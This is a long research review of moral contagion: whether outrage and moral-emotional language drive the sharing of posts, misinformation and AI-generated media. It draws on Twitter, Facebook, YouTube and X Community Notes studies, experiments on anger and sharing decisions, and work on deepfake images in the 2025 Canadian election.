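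*Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,498 participants, in which moral-emotional wording made people more willing to share messages. Because the researchers chose the wording, neither big news nor a popular author can explain the result. This is the best evidence that the 1.13 figure is not just a side effect of important news. But the participants only reported what they would share, and people may be more or less careful when others can see what they repost.

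Attention may be one reason for the effect. An article in Scientific American describes experiments in which people watched a rapid stream of invented tweets, and moral-emotional words such as "abuse" caught their attention more than neutral words such as "maze". But purely moral and purely emotional words did too, so attention cannot explain why only the combination was associated with more reposts on all three topics in the 2017 study.

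Loyalty may be another reason people share outrage, as the outrage view holds. Brady and Van Bavel found that people with stronger partisan identities and more extreme views were more likely to share moral-emotional messages, even after allowing for how strongly they felt about the issue. People saw sharers on their own side as more committed members, but saw those on the other side as less open-minded and less worth talking to. Briefly reminding people of their party had mixed effects on sharing, so the evidence that loyalty makes people share is weaker than the evidence about how sharers are seen.

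The effect also seems to depend on whom people blame. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025), a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when users framed an issue as the fault of individuals. On topics about how institutions govern, the effect weakened or reversed. Emotional language helped ordinary users more than verified and institutional accounts. If this holds elsewhere, moral-emotional language most helps the spread of posts that accuse one named person, as the Pikesville recording did.

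### Whether the emotion is outrage

Moral contagion covers more than the spread of outrage, because the list of moral-emotional words includes "compassion" as well as "hate". In the 2017 study, positive moral-emotional words were associated with 92% more reposts on same-sex marriage, where most tweets were celebratory, and negative ones with 13% fewer. On climate change, only the negative words had a clear effect.

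Brady and colleagues also looked at particular emotions. Anger went with more reposts on climate change but fewer on same-sex marriage, and disgust had no significant effect on any topic. The only consistent result was that sad tweets got about 27% fewer reposts. Since outrage is anger mixed with disgust, the 2017 study gives little direct support to the claim that outrage in particular makes posts spread. It supports a broader claim that moral feeling helps posts spread, with the most effective emotion depending on the mood of the conversation.

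Mentions of the other political side predict sharing much better than moral-emotional words do. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted politicians' names and words such as "leftist" or "right-wing", and noted whether each referred to the poster's own side or the other one. Each word about the other side was associated with 67% more shares, compared with 10% for each moral-emotional word. Words about the poster's own side had no clear association with sharing.

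The reactions suggest that most of these posts about opponents were hostile. On Facebook, each additional word about the other side was associated with roughly twice as many angry reactions, and the angry face was the most popular reaction in seven of the eight sets of posts and tweets. Words about the other side also went with more laughing reactions, so some of the sharing was mockery. Donald Trump's name alone did not explain the result, since general labels for the other side had a larger effect than the names of well-known politicians.

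Rathje and colleagues noticed that emotional words in a post were only weakly related to the reactions it received. A plain sentence such as "President Trump has been impeached" contains no angry words but can provoke strong feelings. Word counts therefore probably underestimate the role of outrage. But the study is correlational, and the posts came from politicians and media accounts with partisan followers. Facebook and Twitter also decided who saw each post, so their ranking systems may explain part of the effect.

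A study of YouTube comes closer to measuring outrage in pictures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, collected 397,897 videos that 7 South Korean and 16 American news channels had published in 2024. People labelled a sample of thumbnails and titles by the moral emotion they expressed, and the researchers trained a model on these labels. One category, condemning other people's morality, is close to outrage. The researchers then compared videos that the model was certain were condemning with videos that it was certain were not:

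| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4% more | Nearly twice as many |
| Likes | 16% more | More than twice as many |
| Comments | 73% more | About three times as many |

Condemnation was the only moral emotion that went with more likes and more comments in both countries. Praise and sympathy for people who suffer mostly went with fewer. This is better evidence for outrage in particular than the 2017 study provides, but Park and colleagues did not measure shares, and a comment does not necessarily pass a video on. In South Korea, the condemning videos had hardly more viewers than the others. The researchers controlled for channel, month and video length but not for subject, and condemnation was most common in coverage of political scandals and trials, which would draw comments however a channel presented them.

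The study also shows that researchers miss many moral emotions when they ignore images. In the American sample, a model given only the titles identified the moral emotions correctly about half the time, while a model also given the thumbnails did so about 80% of the time. Most earlier research on moral contagion used text alone. All of these studies either mixed true and false posts or covered mainstream news, so they cannot show whether outrage helps falsehoods spread more than facts.

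### How likes teach people to express outrage

Outrage could also become more common because other users reward it. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people express more outrage after others have liked or shared their earlier outrage. The study used a classifier trained on 26,000 tweets about five controversies from 2017 to 2019, including the Kavanaugh hearings. Labellers counted a tweet as outrage if its author was reacting to a perceived moral wrong with feelings such as anger, disgust or contempt, and blamed someone or wanted to punish them. The classifier was not simply detecting negative feeling, since its results overlapped only slightly with those of a classifier built for that purpose.

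In a study of 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users, when the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, that user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. This is a small change, but it could add up over months, and politicians with large followings can receive far more than double their usual feedback. The effect was weaker for people who had used Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

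Users with ideologically extreme contacts expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and likes influenced them less. They may have learned from their feeds how much outrage was normal. But outraged people may also choose extreme contacts, and the Twitter data cannot separate the two explanations.

Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. In the first, participants scrolled through twelve tweets from an imaginary network. Half saw mostly outraged tweets, and the rest saw only neutral ones. Participants then chose thirty times which of two tweets to post, and the outraged choice usually earned more likes. On the first choice, people who had seen the outraged feed preferred outrage by odds of about five to one. Both groups chose outrage increasingly often as the rounds went on.

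In the second experiment, participants got more likes for whichever kind of tweet matched the feed. Those who got more likes for neutral tweets learned to post them at least as readily as the others learned to post outrage. People can therefore learn either restraint or outrage from likes, which supports the design view. On real platforms, they will learn outrage only if outraged posts earn more likes. The YouTube and out-group results suggest that such posts often do, but the 2017 results on anger show that it depends on the topic.

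The participants tried to earn likes because the researchers had asked them to, whereas ordinary users have other reasons to post. The study measured displays of outrage, not the feeling, and people might keep posting furious messages after they have stopped feeling angry.

### How people misjudge one another's outrage

Readers tend to overestimate how angry other people are. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had posted, and asked other people to judge the same posts. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the posters reported, especially if they used social media a lot to learn about politics. In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups, and then to believe that hostile language was more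 normal and that the groups were more extreme and more hostile to each other.

Goldenberg and Willer, in *Amplification of emotion on social media*, a commentary on the study, note that heightened emotion online comes partly from how people read posts, not only from those who write and share them. Authors may also display more outrage than they feel. In an interview that Nordot republished, Brady said that early data suggested such exaggeration could not explain the whole gap, but that the study was not designed to separate the two causes.

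This is a problem for studies that rely on labelled posts. The people who label tweets for a classifier are observers too, and may see outrage in a tweet whose author was only mildly annoyed. A classifier trained on their labels can still predict what gets shared, since readers respond to the anger they perceive. But a large number of posts that look furious does not prove that as many people are furious.

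Overestimating the other side's hostility might also make people more likely to believe a fabricated clip of an opponent saying something hateful. The 2023 experiments did not test this.

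## Whether anger makes people share without checking

Anger makes people more willing to share news. In one set of experiments, it also made them decide faster and share more from sources they had been told were unreliable. The same research did not show that anger makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Outrage also helps true news spread, so false news seems to benefit mainly because it provokes more outrage. Almost all of this evidence concerns news links and headlines, not fabricated pictures or voices.

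### How much faster false news travels

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) traced how fact-checked stories spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They looked for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, such as Snopes or PolitiFact, then collected the tweet each reply was answering and its retweets. This gave them about 126,000 cascades involving some 3 million people.

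False stories spread further and faster in every subject area. A true story took about six times as long as a false one to reach 1,500 people. Few true stories reached more than 1,000 people, while the largest 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Popular accounts can't explain the gap, because people who spread falsehoods had fewer followers than people who spread the truth. A false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted after controlling for follower numbers, account age and activity. Automated accounts sped up true and false stories about equally, so the difference came from human users.

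True stories were more likely than false ones to appear in more than 1,000 separate cascades, each started by someone who posted the story independently. People hear about a major true event from many outlets at once, so comparing single cascades probably understates how many people the news reaches.

Vosoughi and colleagues thought that novelty explained part of the difference in how true and false rumours spread. They compared the rumours with tweets that about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours resembled those tweets less than the true ones did. They also counted emotional words in the replies. False stories drew more surprise and disgust, while true ones drew more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust. Outrage combines anger and disgust, and neither list includes anger, so the results only partly support the idea that outrage helps false stories spread.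 Counting disgusted words also can't separate moral disgust from other kinds.

### More infectious, but the same shape

A large cascade will usually be deeper and broader than a small one, so spreading "deeper" and "more broadly" may only mean being bigger. To test this, Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander's *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021) compared the shapes of true and false cascades of matching sizes, sampled from the same Twitter data. Nearly all the structural differences disappeared. If a true story and a false one had each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart from the pattern of reposts, according to Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). The method can detect real differences in shape, since differences remained when Juul and Ugander applied it to cascades of petitions, videos,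 pictures and news.

They concluded that false news differs mainly in its infectiousness, meaning how readily people who see it pass it on. A modest difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. Suppose each post of a true story leads to 0.5 reposts on average. Those lead to another 0.25, then 0.125, and so on, for an average cascade of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 posts. If a false story is 70% more infectious, each post leads to 0.85 reposts, and the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7 posts.

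The shape stays the same because infectiousness affects how long a cascade keeps growing, not who passes the story to whom. *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, a set of lecture slides by Juul, illustrates this with simulated epidemics. A more infectious disease causes more large outbreaks, but among outbreaks of the same size, each possible tree of infections is as likely as it is for a less infectious disease.

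Ugander concluded from this that restraining accounts with many followers, or flagging stories that have passed through long chains, would slow true and false news equally, so platforms should instead make false news less infectious, for example by prompting users to think about accuracy. But the finding about shape rests on trees that researchers had to reconstruct, and matching cascades by size does not remove errors in the reconstruction. Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, even when the user found the tweet through somebody else. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that working out the real path takes many assumptions, and that the scope for error grows with the size of the cascade.

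### Which stories researchers count

Both studies used stories that fact-checkers had chosen to investigate. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already attracting attention or seem dangerous, so dull falsehoods rarely enter the data. Vosoughi and colleagues tested for this bias by having three students judge the truth of 13,240 further cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. The students agreed on about 90% of them, and false rumours again spread further and faster than true ones.

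A different sample gave the opposite result. *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2022) analysed 15,256 tweets that volunteers had assessed in Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes, in 2021 and early 2022. Tweets the volunteers called misleading got about 37% fewer retweets than those they called not misleading, allowing for the author's followers and the tweet's tone. Hardly anyone could see the notes at the time, so they can't have slowed the misleading tweets much. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found the same pattern after the system had expanded.

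However, only 872 of the tweets in this sample, or 6%, were in the "not misleading" comparison group. People probably don't write a note defending a tweet unless it is already prominent or disputed, which would make these true tweets look more viral than true tweets in general. Drolsbach and Pröllochs also found that volunteers tended to pick posts by influential accounts, while professional fact-checkers tended to pick rumours shared by less influential people, so neither sample is representative of what people post.

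Facebook data from the 2020 American election complicate the evidence further, because misinformation there spread more slowly than other posts. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), a team that included Meta employees, examined about a billion posts that American adults had shared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. They could follow the real chains of shares, which the Twitter researchers could not. Misinformation moved through long chains of ordinary users, while most other content spread from Pages, the accounts that celebrities and news outlets use to reach unlimited numbers of followers.

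The researchers think Facebook's rules were the likely reason. A Page that fact-checkers had caught twice in 90 days lost visibility, as did a Group caught three times, but the policy did not cover personal accounts, so false stories could still pass from friend to friend. The study also has a selection problem. According to Northeastern Global News, it counted as misinformation only posts that outside fact-checkers had labelled false.

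False news does not always spread faster than true news. It spread several times faster on Twitter among stories that fact-checkers chose, but more slowly on Facebook under rules that restricted Pages.

### What enraged readers share

None of these studies was designed to test whether outrage helps false news spread. McLoughlin, Brady, Crockett and colleagues tested this using eight sets of posts and two experiments. They collected 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, some from 2017 and the rest from August 2020 to February 2021.

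They classified sources instead of stories, so the results did not depend on which stories fact-checkers had chosen to check. A link counted as misinformation if professional assessors had rated the website as low in quality, and as trustworthy if they had rated it highly. Low-rated sites produced more articles that fact-checkers judged false or misleading. But the method still misclassifies accurate articles from low-rated sites and false articles from high-rated ones, as do the website counts that the sceptics cite.

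A second problem is that people who share links to low-quality websites may have angrier followers, who would respond furiously to anything. For one pair of datasets, the researchers therefore matched audiences by collecting trustworthy links from users who had also posted links to low-rated sources. Other datasets used articles or websites that Russia's Internet Research Agency had promoted, because the researchers reasoned that its operatives had chosen all of them to provoke.

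On Twitter, the researchers used a classifier to detect outrage in people's responses. The ratios below compare groups of tweets.

| Links on Twitter | Outrage in responses, misinformation compared with trustworthy | Shares of trustworthy links, with outrage compared with without | Shares of misinformation links, with outrage compared with without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles the Russian agency had posted, 2017 | 2.66 | 2.42 | 3.31 |
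| Websites the agency had used, 2020–21 | 1.87 | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| Links posted by the same users, 2020–21 | 1.57 | 10.15 | 6.89 |

The ratios for outrage in responses are odds ratios. If 20% of responses to trustworthy links contained outrage, a ratio of 1.57 would mean that about 28% of responses to misinformation did, and a ratio of 2.66 would mean about 40%. The gap is smallest when the same users posted both kinds of link, which suggests that part of the larger gaps reflects who was reading. On Facebook, links to low-rated sources drew more angry-face reactions in all the datasets, and the difference was again smallest when the same users posted both kinds.

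Tweets that drew outrage also got more shares, whatever their source. In the two Russian datasets, outrage was associated with a larger increase in shares for misinformation than for trustworthy news, but among links from the same users, the increase was larger for trustworthy news. On Facebook, anger predicted sharing slightly more strongly for misinformation in every dataset, with an average coefficient of 0.59 compared with 0.52. The researchers conclude only that outrage helps misinformation at least as much as it helps trustworthy news. Low-quality sources gain an advantage because they provoke outrage more often.

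These results are correlations. A link that reaches more people will collect more shares and more angry reactions, but the relationship on Facebook remained when the researchers controlled for audience size. However, Facebook released only totals for each link, so the people who clicked the angry face may not be the people who shared it.

An experiment came closer to showing that outrage causes sharing. Researchers showed 730 Americans twenty headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false, and that an earlier group had rated for how outrageous they were. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, by 0.25 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.40). They were about equally willing to share true and false headlines, and outrage raised their willingness to share both by the same amount. The researchers selected existing headlines instead of rewording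 the same ones, so the outrageous headlines may also have differed in other ways, such as seeming more important or surprising.

### Sharing for accuracy and sharing for other reasons

Researchers divide the motives for sharing into epistemic and non-epistemic ones. An epistemic motive is the wish to pass on accurate information. Non-epistemic motives are all the others, such as the wish to take a moral stand, or the loyalty and habit that proponents of the outrage view emphasise.

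One of two signs of these motives that McLoughlin and colleagues looked for was how often people on Facebook shared a link without opening it. Links with more angry reactions had more of these blind shares. For the Russian agency's articles in 2017, anger predicted blind sharing more strongly for misinformation (0.63) than for trustworthy news (0.50). In the two later datasets the figures were nearly equal, at 0.33 for misinformation and 0.31 for trustworthy news in one, and 0.31 and 0.30 in the other.

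Every other emotional reaction predicted blind sharing about as strongly as anger did. The researchers take this to mean that emotions in general, not just outrage, make people less concerned with accuracy. Popularity may also explain some of the correlation, since widely shared links tend to get more reactions of all kinds and more blind shares.

Whether people open an article is also a poor measure of whether they check it. Someone can read a fabricated story to the end without learning that it is false, and someone who has read about an event elsewhere may reasonably share a link without clicking. The measure doesn't apply to a fabricated video that plays in the feed, because viewers can see it without opening anything.

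The other test measured discernment, which is how much more willing people are to believe or share true items than false ones. Another 745 participants rated the accuracy of the headlines, and they rated the true ones 0.65 points higher than the false ones. Outrage did not significantly change this difference. The estimated change was 0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.68, so the experiment can't rule out that outrage made people considerably better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

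The researchers compared two predictions. If people fear for their reputations when they share something outrageous, outrage should make them more careful and improve their discernment. If outrage encourages loyalty and other motives besides accuracy, discernment should stay the same and blind sharing should rise. The results fit the second prediction, but an imprecise experiment would often find no change in discernment even if outrage had affected it, which weakens the argument about motives.

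Asking people directly gives better evidence that some share things they know to be false. In *Moral deliberation reduces people's intentions to share headlines* (2026), psychologists argue that most remedies wrongly assume that people spread falsehoods by accident. Their reanalysis of a British survey, in the paper's supplement, found that social media users who had identified a political claim as false still said they would share it 17.5% of the time. This is a sizeable minority, but in more than four cases out of five, people who recognised a claim as false said they would not share it.

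The higher infectiousness of false news may also have a social explanation. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022), a response to Juul and Ugander, compares sharing to gossip. It argues that believing a false story gave people no more reason to share it than believing a true one, so something else about the story, such as its strangeness, must have motivated them. *Three diverse motives for information sharing* suggests that people may share enraging posts because they think the information is useful, for example to encourage others to vote, or because they expect friends to enjoy it. Readers who oppose Trump, for instance, can welcome a post that says "Trump is a liar". The paper did not test either idea.

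Plausibility still seems to matter. *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts* (2023) reports that, among misleading posts in the Birdwatch pilot, those that volunteers considered easy to believe spread further. If sharers did not care at all whether a story was true, obviously false posts should spread just as far. This evidence is correlational, and the volunteers may have judged a post more believable because it had already spread widely. But it fits the British survey, where recognising a claim as false put most people off sharing it.

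### Anger, disgust and the decision to share

Anger and disgust, the two parts of outrage, may affect sharing differently. Haoyang Jiang, Hongbo Yu, Shenyuan Guo and Xiaozhe Peng separated them in *Moral anger accelerates misinformation sharing* (2026). Dolan (2026) describes the paper's three experiments, all in China, in *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*.

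In one study, 223 people read 24 false headlines about acts ranging from neutral to gravely immoral. Each headline carried a label rating its source from 0% to 100% credible. People were more willing to share headlines from credible sources and headlines about serious wrongdoing. Those asked to judge how immoral the events were reacted more strongly to serious wrongdoing. Judging either accuracy or morality made people rely less on the source label.

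Another experiment compared anger and disgust directly. The researchers asked 116 students to rate their anger, their disgust or something neutral before deciding whether to share each of 18 false headlines. Students who had focused on their anger were more willing than the other two groups to share headlines from sources with low credibility. Disgust made no difference. Peng said this contrast surprised the team most. It fits theories in which anger drives people to confront a wrong while disgust drives them to avoid it. The disgusted replies that Vosoughi and colleagues found under false stories therefore may not explain the extra retweets.

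The last experiment tested how anger affects the decision itself. Sixty-three students wrote about a memory that made them intensely angry, then judged 36 true and false headlines labelled as having low, ambiguous or high credibility. The researchers analysed the students' choices and response times with a drift-diffusion model. In *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing* (2024), Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues had already applied this type of model to the sharing of misleading news.

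The model treats a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. It can be pictured as a marker that starts halfway between two lines, one for "share" and one for "don't share". What the person notices about the headline pushes the marker towards one of the lines, with some random movement along the way, and the person decides when the marker touches a line. The drift rate is how strongly the evidence pushes the marker in one direction. The decision threshold is the distance between the lines, which sets how much evidence the person needs before deciding, and it is higher for cautious people.

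In the simplest version of the model, the probability of sharing is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*va*))

where *v* is the drift rate, positive if the evidence favours sharing, and *a* is the distance between the lines. Suppose *v* is 1 for true headlines and −1 for false ones. A calm person with *a* = 2 will share 88% of the true headlines and 12% of the false ones. If anger halves the distance to 1, the person will share 73% of the true headlines and 27% of the false ones, and the average decision will take less than a third of the time. (These numbers are an illustration, not the experiment's results.) The angry person can tell the headlines apart as well as before, since *v* has not changed, but acts before using that ability fully.

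Jiang and colleagues found that anger lowered students' threshold without changing their ability to distinguish true from false headlines. This is a problem for the information view, because someone who decides in a second may not take in a label that would have changed their mind. But slowing the decision down should help, since angry people can still tell true headlines from false ones.

A lower threshold makes both hasty sharing and hasty refusals more likely, so it does not by itself make people share more. In the example, the angry person shares fewer true headlines. Total sharing rises only if people would normally refuse most of what they see. This is probably true on real platforms, since González-Bailón and colleagues note that most users look at posts but rarely share them.

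The experiments were limited because the groups were small and participants said what they would share instead of sharing it with people they knew. The anger in the last experiment was not quite outrage, because it came from a personal memory and not from a moral wrong in the headline. But this also means the effect can't be due to angrier headlines being more interesting. Peng adds that people in other countries may react differently.

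### Results that disagree

False news also made people angry in other experiments. In *When Good People Make Fake News Go Viral*, 184 participants felt angrier after fake climate news than after real news, and the effect was stronger when rude comments followed. In *Emotions in misinformation studies*, a preregistered survey experiment with 422 people in Austria, false COVID-19 news also provoked more anger than real news, but people's mood beforehand was unrelated to how well they told the two apart. Anger in that experiment looks more like a reaction to false news than a state that makes people believe it.

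Studies of real cascades disagree about whether anger spreads falsehoods. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020), which used data from the Chinese platform Weibo, attributes the wider spread of fake news to anger. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion* found that true rumours had larger cascades when their language was more negative, and false rumours when it was more positive. An increase of one standard deviation in positive language went with cascades that were 61% larger for false rumours than for true ones. The study's measure of negative language combined all negative words, so angry rumours may have behaved differently from sad or frightening ones.

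Strong emotion can also prompt people to check. One study in *Willingness to share information on social media*, a review of research from 2020 to 2024, found that people were most willing to share emotional content when they felt both anger and anxiety. Another found that negative appeals made false claims more credible when the claims seemed to come from an authority, but excessive negative appeals made readers suspicious enough to verify the claims, which reduced sharing.

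## Whether AI-made media spreads through outrage

On X, AI-made misleading posts get more reposts and likes than other misleading posts, but nobody has shown that outrage is the reason. The AI-made posts are more often entertaining and less often negative than other misinformation. But in experiments, negative pictures made people more willing to share fabricated political news, so outrage may help political fakes spread even if it does little for other kinds. The largest datasets are limited to posts that somebody noticed and reported as misleading.

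### Misleading posts on X from 2023 to January 2025

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, each with at least one Community Note that raters had found helpful. They used a language model, Gemma 3, to look for mentions of AI in the notes rather than signs of it in the posts themselves, and counted a post as AI-made if a helpful note indicated that it was. By this method, 6,024 of the posts, or 7.3%, were AI-made.

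Gemma 3 also judged each post's tone, subject, believability and potential for harm from its text, pictures and video stills.

| | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Negative in tone | 60.6% | 72.3% |
| Positive in tone | 12.4% | 10.1% |
| About entertainment | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| About politics | 38.8% | 46.9% |
| About health | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| Hard to believe | 76.8% | 61.5% |
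| Little potential for harm | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| Average number of followers | 596,000 | 882,000 |

AI-made posts came from smaller accounts but received on average 17% more reposts, 48% more likes and 40% more impressions (the number of times X showed a post to someone). This could be partly because of their subjects, or because more of them contain pictures or video, so the researchers ran the same kind of regression as in the moral contagion studies, controlling for tone, subject, believability, harm, type of media and the author's account. AI-made posts still received 16% more reposts, 19% more likes and 12% more impressions.

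Negative posts got 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, but about 10% fewer impressions. This implies roughly 40% more reposts per impression, so people who saw negative posts were more likely to repost them. Positive posts got about 14% more reposts than neutral ones.

The study did not test whether negativity makes AI fakes spread. Its regression has separate terms for AI origin and tone but none for their combination, so it assumes that the two effects multiply. A negative AI-made post is therefore predicted to get 1.16 × 1.265, or about 1.47, times the reposts of a neutral post made without AI. The model could not detect whether negativity helps AI-made posts twice as much as others, or not at all. Since 93% of the posts were not AI-made, the 26.5% increase for negative posts mostly describes ordinary misinformation.

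Tone does not seem to explain why AI-made posts get more reposts. If each tone, negative or positive, raises reposts by the same percentage for AI-made posts as for others, AI-made posts should get about 2% fewer reposts, because a smaller share of them is negative. Tone could explain their lead only if negativity helped them far more than it helps other posts.

Tone is also a poor measure of outrage, because sad and frightening posts are negative too, and Gemma 3 classified the attitude a post conveyed, not how readers reacted. It received stills from videos but no sound, so some enraging fakes, such as cloned voices, may not have been counted as negative. Even so, three in five AI-made posts were negative, so the difference from other misinformation is a matter of degree.

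If three quarters of AI-made posts are hard to believe, as the ratings indicate, many people who repost them may know that they are fake and be sharing a joke. Faster verification would then change little, because those people have not been fooled. Posts that Gemma 3 rated more believable got fewer likes and impressions, whereas in Twitter's Birdwatch pilot, misleading posts spread further if volunteers thought them easy to believe. Jokes may explain part of this difference, but the ratings also came from a model in one case and from volunteers in the other.

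### What CONVEX adds

Image and video generators improved greatly after January 2025. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) extended the record to January 2026 with a dataset called CONVEX. They started with 1.8 million Community Notes that described posts as misleading, including notes X never displayed, and kept those that mentioned a picture or video. After dropping posts that were no longer accessible, they had 66,135 note-post pairs with an image and 86,131 with a video.

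They sorted the pairs into miscaptioned, edited and AI-made media using keywords in the notes and two rounds of classification by Gemma 3. They checked 600 pairs by hand and agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-made images and 87% of those for AI-made videos.

| | Share of image pairs | Virality share, images | Share of video pairs | Virality share, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 0.91 | 75.6% | 0.97 |
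| Edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 9.3% | 1.13 |
| AI-made | 16.3% | 1.56 | 12.8% | 1.25 |

The virality share shows whether a category appears among the most popular posts more often than its numbers would predict. Chrysidis and colleagues added up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and called a post viral if its total was in the top 1% for that month and type of media. Then they calculated:

virality share = (category's share of viral posts) / (category's share of all posts)

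Suppose volunteers flag 10,000 images in a month, of which 1,630 are AI-made (the 16.3% in the table) and 100 go viral. If AI-made images were as likely to go viral as the others, they would make up about 16 of the 100. With a virality share of 1.56, they make up about 25. An AI-made image then has a 1.56% chance of going viral, compared with about 0.9% for the rest.

Miscaptioned images would still make up more than half of the viral ones in this example, because there are so many of them. This supports the sceptics' argument that old photographs with new captions still work well enough for most purposes. But the number of notes about AI-made media has climbed steadily, with jumps after companies released new generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

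The virality share mostly reflects likes. In Drolsbach and colleagues' data, the average misleading post had about 10,000 likes but only 1,400 reposts, so likes dominate a ranking based on their sum. A figure of 1.56 therefore does not mean that people reposted AI-made images 1.56 times as often.

Chrysidis and colleagues examined this difference with an engagement index. For each post they took the logarithm of one plus the number of reposts, so that a few enormous posts would not swamp the rest. They then calculated how many standard deviations the result was above or below that month's average, and did the same for replies and likes. The index is:

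*E* = *z*(reposts) + *z*(replies) − 2 × *z*(likes)

A post scores −2 if its likes are one standard deviation above average and its reposts and replies are average. It scores +2 if its likes are average and its reposts and replies are both one standard deviation above average. Miscaptioned posts had higher median scores than AI-made posts for both images and videos. People were thus more inclined to argue about or share miscaptioned posts, and to like AI-made ones.

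Park and colleagues found that YouTube videos condemning somebody's morals gained comments more than they gained likes. If outrage were the main reason AI-made posts succeed, those posts should show the same pattern, but they gain likes more than comments.

However, people also like angry posts to show agreement, so likes don't rule out outrage. Chrysidis and colleagues also did not control for a post's subject or author. In the data of Drolsbach and colleagues, AI-made posts led by 48% in likes and 17% in reposts before controlling for subject and author, but by 19% and 16% afterwards. Most of the extra likes therefore seem to come from the subjects and authors of AI-made posts, not from AI itself. A median also describes the typical post, so it would hardly change if a few hundred enraging fakes had spread exactly as the outrage view predicts.

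### Affection, nostalgia and mockery

People respond to many AI-made pictures with affection rather than outrage. Corvinus University's *Don't be fooled* describes AI-made images on Facebook that mostly showed nostalgic or touching scenes, such as elderly people, village life and children whose birthdays had been forgotten. Most users believed the pictures were real, and many offered comfort to the people in them or told stories of their own.

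On TikTok, much AI-made material about politicians is plainly meant to be funny. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, searched for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and coded the top 30 results by hand. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-made imagery, compared with a few per cent on Instagram. Under the hashtags for Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, most of it mocked authority figures, for example by turning them into toddlers. More than 80% of the AI-made material looked photographic, but its subjects were often too absurd to believe.

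An AI-made video that its creator labels honestly can still deceive people when others repost it. The creator of one clip, who ran a YouTube channel of synthetic explosions, had disclosed that it was AI-made, but other users posted it on TikTok as real footage from Iran. These posts were both synthetic and miscaptioned. Researchers who have to put such a post into one category will attribute its spread either to AI or to the caption, when both contributed.

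### Posts that somebody noticed

Both large datasets on X contain only posts that at least one volunteer thought worth correcting, which can make AI-made posts look more viral than they are. Suppose that 1,000 AI-made posts and 1,000 miscaptioned posts spread equally well. In each group, 100 posts get 1,000 reposts and the other 900 get 10. Volunteers write notes on half the popular posts in each group. They also write notes on 90 of the obscure miscaptioned posts, because an image search quickly finds the original photograph, but on only 18 of the obscure AI-made ones, which have no original to find. The miscaptioned posts with notes then average about 364 reposts, and the AI-made posts with notes average about 738.

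Nobody knows the size or even the direction of this bias, since visible glitches might make obscure AI fakes easier to catch. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-made posts received their first note later and received fewer notes, which fits the example but doesn't prove it.

The data of Drolsbach and colleagues include only posts whose notes were rated helpful, which requires raters to agree. A fake that enrages one party and delights the other may divide the raters, so the sample may lack many of the posts most relevant to the outrage view. CONVEX includes such posts, but also posts that a note writer wrongly called misleading. Neither dataset includes fakes that nobody recognised.

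One way around this problem is to collect posts first and look for AI afterwards. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, using 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the week of the vote in April 2025. Their detection software, trained on millions of real and synthetic images, flagged 5.86% of the images in the posts as AI-made. In a test on images from the same platforms, it correctly identified 99% of the real images and 78% of the AI-made ones, so the true share was probably somewhat higher.

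The AI-made images accounted for nearly 8% of the posts with images on X but received only 0.52% of the views, and the politically harmful ones received 0.12%. About half were harmless political jokes or had nothing to do with politics. Images that attacked people, including those aimed at identity groups, were among the least viewed, the opposite of what we would expect if outrage alone drove their spread. Fabricated images that looked like news photographs were rarer but drew more views than most other political categories, so realism may have mattered more than hostility.

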